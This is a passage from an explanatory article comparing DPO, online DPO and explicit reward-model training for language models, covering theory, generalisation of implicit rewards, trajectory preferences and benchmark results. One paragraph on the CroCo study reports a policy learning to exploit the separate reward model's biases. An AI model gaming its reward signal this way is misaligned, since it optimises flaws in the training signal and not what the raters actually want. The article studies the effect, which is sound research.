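If the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same rewards, but not the true one, DPO and reward-model training perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both. Shi and colleagues assume that the raters themselves label the new pairs, so online DPO has information that the other methods lack. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot, even online DPO may fail to match reward-model training.

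They also explain why a policy might need more capacity than a reward model. Suppose an answer has two words and raters care only about the second, with a reward of 2 for a good one and 0 for a bad one. After one possible first word, the reference policy continues well 90% of the time, and after another only 10%. With α at 1, the values of the two first words are

$$\log(0.9e^2+0.1)=1.91 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log(0.1e^2+0.9)=0.49.$$

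The best policy therefore multiplies the odds of choosing the first of these words over the other by e^1.42, or about 4.1. The reward model can ignore the opening word, but the policy has to learn how every opening affects what the reference policy is likely to write next.

DPO can need more data than learning a reward model first. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-word answers in which the reward depends on only k of d features, but the best policy depends on nearly all of them. With n comparisons, the squared error shrinks roughly as k log(d)/n for the reward model and as d/n for DPO. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, which is in line with an estimate they cite, the reward model's squared error is about a third of DPO's.

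But the method with this advantage searches for the best set of k features, which can take far too much computation. For a practical alternative, the guaranteed error shrinks only as the square root of k log(d)/n. Ignoring constants, a million comparisons in this example give errors of about 0.0003 for the exhaustive search, 0.019 for the practical method and 0.001 for DPO. So the theorem shows that reward learning can need less data, but it doesn't guarantee this for an ordinary reward model.

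Shi and colleagues tested their theory on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. When they restricted the policy by freezing half its layers, training with the exact reward beat online DPO, but when they restricted the reward model instead, online DPO did better. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward models were more accurate than DPO's implicit reward, especially when data were scarce.

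If DPO lags only because it has too few comparisons, more comparisons should narrow the gap. Swamy and colleagues trained on different fractions of their dataset, and the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points. They suggest that even the full dataset was too small to determine the best policy. A policy network that cannot represent the best behaviour would also explain the constant gap, because more data would not remove that limit.

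However, limited capacity can't be the whole explanation, because online DPO found a better policy with the same network. The original pairs may have led DPO to a poor compromise that favours the most frequent pairs, as in Gopalan and colleagues' example. New pairs from the current policy would shift that compromise towards answers the policy gives.

### Why implicit rewards depend on wording

In the A, B, C example, nothing connects C with the other answers. Real networks do connect answers, so they generalise to answers outside the data. Suppose A, B and C differ only in politeness, which is 0, ½ and 1, and the model's log probabilities change in proportion to it. If the reference policy gives all three equal probability and B's reward should be 1 higher than A's, DPO gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. This is correct if more politeness is always better, but not if C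 is so polite that it annoys people.

Song and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that DPO can find a good answer that isn't in the data. A reward model can extrapolate too. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) finds that implicit and explicit rewards generalise differently, even when they come from the same network and the same comparisons.

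An explicit reward model calculates its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so a training step that raises the score of one usually raises the others too. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, so making one wording more likely can make another wording of the same answer less likely.

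The difference is clearest for answers of a single token. Let u_y be the vector that the model stores for token y, and h(x) its representation of the prompt. Then

$$\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi(y^-\mid x) = (u_{y^+}-u_{y^-})\cdot h(x).$$

If DPO training changes only the token vectors, it changes only the vectors of tokens in the dataset. Two tokens absent from the dataset keep equal implicit rewards, so DPO's accuracy on such pairs stays at 50%. An explicit reward model can still rank them correctly if their representations resemble those of tokens in its training data.

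Razin and colleagues tested this by training models to prefer four expressions of agreement to four of disagreement. The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original expressions perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were about 2% accurate, so they nearly always ranked the wrong answer higher.

The differences were smaller on ordinary datasets. The next table gives the average accuracy of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. *New wording* means paraphrases and translations for the chat data, and a different set of maths answers for the maths data.

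| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward was 10 points better when models trained on chat were tested on maths and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Explicit reward models therefore do not always generalise better. They do generalise better to new wording, which matters when a policy keeps producing new versions of the answers in the dataset.

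Razin and colleagues also dispute the idea that implicit rewards are inaccurate because a model trained with DPO has to learn to write good answers as well as judge them. They tested this on a puzzle that requires a route visiting every point of a network exactly once and returning to the start, which is easy to check but usually hard to find. The implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward, even though the model behind the implicit reward could not produce any correct routes.

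This is possible because an implicit reward measures a change in probability. If training makes a correct route 20,000 times as likely, its reward is high, but if its probability started at 10⁻²⁰, it is still negligible. The result shows that a DPO-trained model can judge responses well but generate them poorly. It does not refute Swamy and colleagues, whose theory concerns the quality of the trained policy.

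### Preferences over long trajectories

In a sequential task, a reward model has another use. It can assign rewards to single steps, and a learner can then work out the long-term consequences of each action. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that comparisons of complete trajectories can be enough for this, without any further practice in the environment. They assume that:

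1. The raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and judge trajectories by total reward.
2. The data cover the best policy. If that policy reaches a state and takes a particular action there with some probability, the behaviour policy must do so with at least 1/C of that probability.
3. The learner's set of possible reward functions includes the true one.
4. Its set of possible value functions is rich enough to represent the values of the policies it considers, and remains so when it looks one step further ahead.

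For trajectories with H steps and n comparisons, the learned policy then falls short of the best one by at most roughly

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}},$$

multiplied by a constant that depends on the raters. Doubling the length of the task requires 16 times as many comparisons for the same absolute error. The constant may also be large if long trajectories differ so much that raters nearly always agree, since such comparisons contain little information.

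In the block task, the best policy always carries the block. The careful program carries it 75% of the time, so C is 1.33 for its recordings. The hasty program carries it 25% of the time, so C is 4, and learning from its recordings takes about three times as many comparisons. If a program never carried the block, C would be infinite.

The algorithm fits rewards to the comparisons and values to those rewards. Where the data are inconclusive, it uses a pessimistic estimate of the candidate policy's value. It uses the recorded states and actions but not the behaviour policy's action probabilities, even when transitions are random. The theorem therefore identifies a setting where a learner needs good coverage but no policy labels. It doesn't apply to unfinished segments, or to raters who judge by something other than total reward.

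Ren and Xie also show that some forms of feedback can be much harder to learn from. Suppose each trajectory has a label showing only whether every step succeeded, and the aim is to maximise the chance of complete success. In the worst case, learning a reasonably good policy for 20 steps takes more than 260,000 trajectories, and each extra step doubles that number. This holds even when the data cover the best policy well, but the result is for success labels, not comparisons.

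Developers can reduce the number of comparisons by choosing them carefully. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) train several reward models and a value function for each. They then request a comparison of the two recordings whose difference in value varies most between two of the value functions. If one function rates the recordings 5 and 3 and another rates them 3 and 5, the comparison is useful. If the second rates them 7 and 5, both put the first recording ahead by 2, so the comparison would add little. The method also uses a smaller discount factor where the value estimates differ, to keep the policy from relying on doubtful future rewards. It achieved strong results on MetaWorld tasks with as few as ten comparisons.

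Demonstrations can also help. In *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) first imitate an expert, then ask for preferences between new trajectories, using only policies that the demonstrations make plausible. Their bound on the total loss from imperfect choices over a fixed number of queries approaches zero as the number of demonstrations grows. This result relies on knowing that the demonstrations came from an expert, which is a crude kind of policy label because it doesn't include how probable each action was.

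In the robot-arm experiments, PPL had a higher average success rate than P-IQL, even though only P-IQL uses an explicit reward model. An explicit reward model is therefore not essential in sequential tasks.

### When DPO does as well or better

Fresh samples can also make a reward model's errors more harmful. *CroCo* (2026) compares offline and online DPO on EuroLLM-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model for European languages. Offline DPO improved the average score on Danish tasks by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the original model and was less stable. The paper attributes this to the policy learning to exploit the biases of the separate reward model that labelled the answers. In offline DPO, the reward model labels a fixed set of answers once, so training can't uncover new mistakes for the policy to exploit.

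These differences are small and come from one language, so they don't outweigh the larger gap Swamy and colleagues found. The two studies also used different reward models. Swamy and colleagues trained theirs on human comparisons of the same kind of summary the policy had to write, which should have made its labels more reliable.

DPO's original pairs can also work about as well as new ones. When Swamy and colleagues sampled all the summaries from the reference policy and had GPT-4o label them, offline DPO did about as well as online DPO that started from the same reference policy. The online version differed only in using a reward model's labels instead of GPT-4o's. New pairs improved the results only when they were sampled from the DPO-trained policy.

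This suggests that developers could improve DPO by changing which pairs they spend their labelling budget on. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats this choice as an experimental design problem and selects pairs for their effect on the final policy, whereas earlier methods selected them to learn an accurate reward.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared training methods using the same code, data and model family, Qwen 2.5. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at school-level maths problems, not from human raters. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K. SimPO is a version of DPO that has no reference policy and adjusts for the length of each answer.

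| | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Imitating worked solutions | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| Online reinforcement learning | 58.0% | Not tested |

Online reinforcement learning beat DPO by 8.9 points on the smaller model, but even imitation beat DPO there. On the larger model, DPO was well ahead of imitation. The online result for the larger model is missing, so we can't tell whether online reinforcement learning would still have led.

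These differences may come partly from how the models format their answers. Before training, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under the strict marking scheme but 62.9% when the marking allowed other formats. On the harder MATH problems, five methods scored within 0.6 points of one another with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and online reinforcement learning no longer scored highest. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on tasks similar to the training data. The study provides less evidence about reward models trained on human preferences, because it used no human preference data.

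DPO also needs less compute and is simpler to run. Li's reinforcement learning runs each needed two GPUs, while the offline runs each needed one. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, online DPO required 25 new summaries for every post and a reward model to rank them. PPO usually also trains a value network. The reward model can be fairly small, though. Shi and colleagues note that OpenAI used one with 6 billion parameters to train the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT.

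### Combining the methods

Current training methods often combine DPO with a reward model. According to Razin and colleagues, developers use reward models in reinforcement learning and also to label pairs for DPO, filter training data and choose among several answers from a trained model. A model trained with DPO may therefore still depend on an explicit reward model for its data.

The technical report *Apertus 1.5* (2026) shows that offline DPO was still a serious option in October 2026. It describes a family of open models, including one with 70 billion parameters. The developers tuned the learning rate, KL penalty and batch size for offline DPO, a length-adjusted version and online DPO, and compared ways of combining offline and online training.

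For problems with checkable answers, a program can replace the reward model. Swamy and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two early reasoning models, were trained by reinforcement learning on their own fresh attempts. A program that checks the final answer doesn't need to estimate a score for an unfamiliar solution, as a reward model does for answer C. But it can check only what its test covers, so developers still need preferences for qualities such as clarity and tone.
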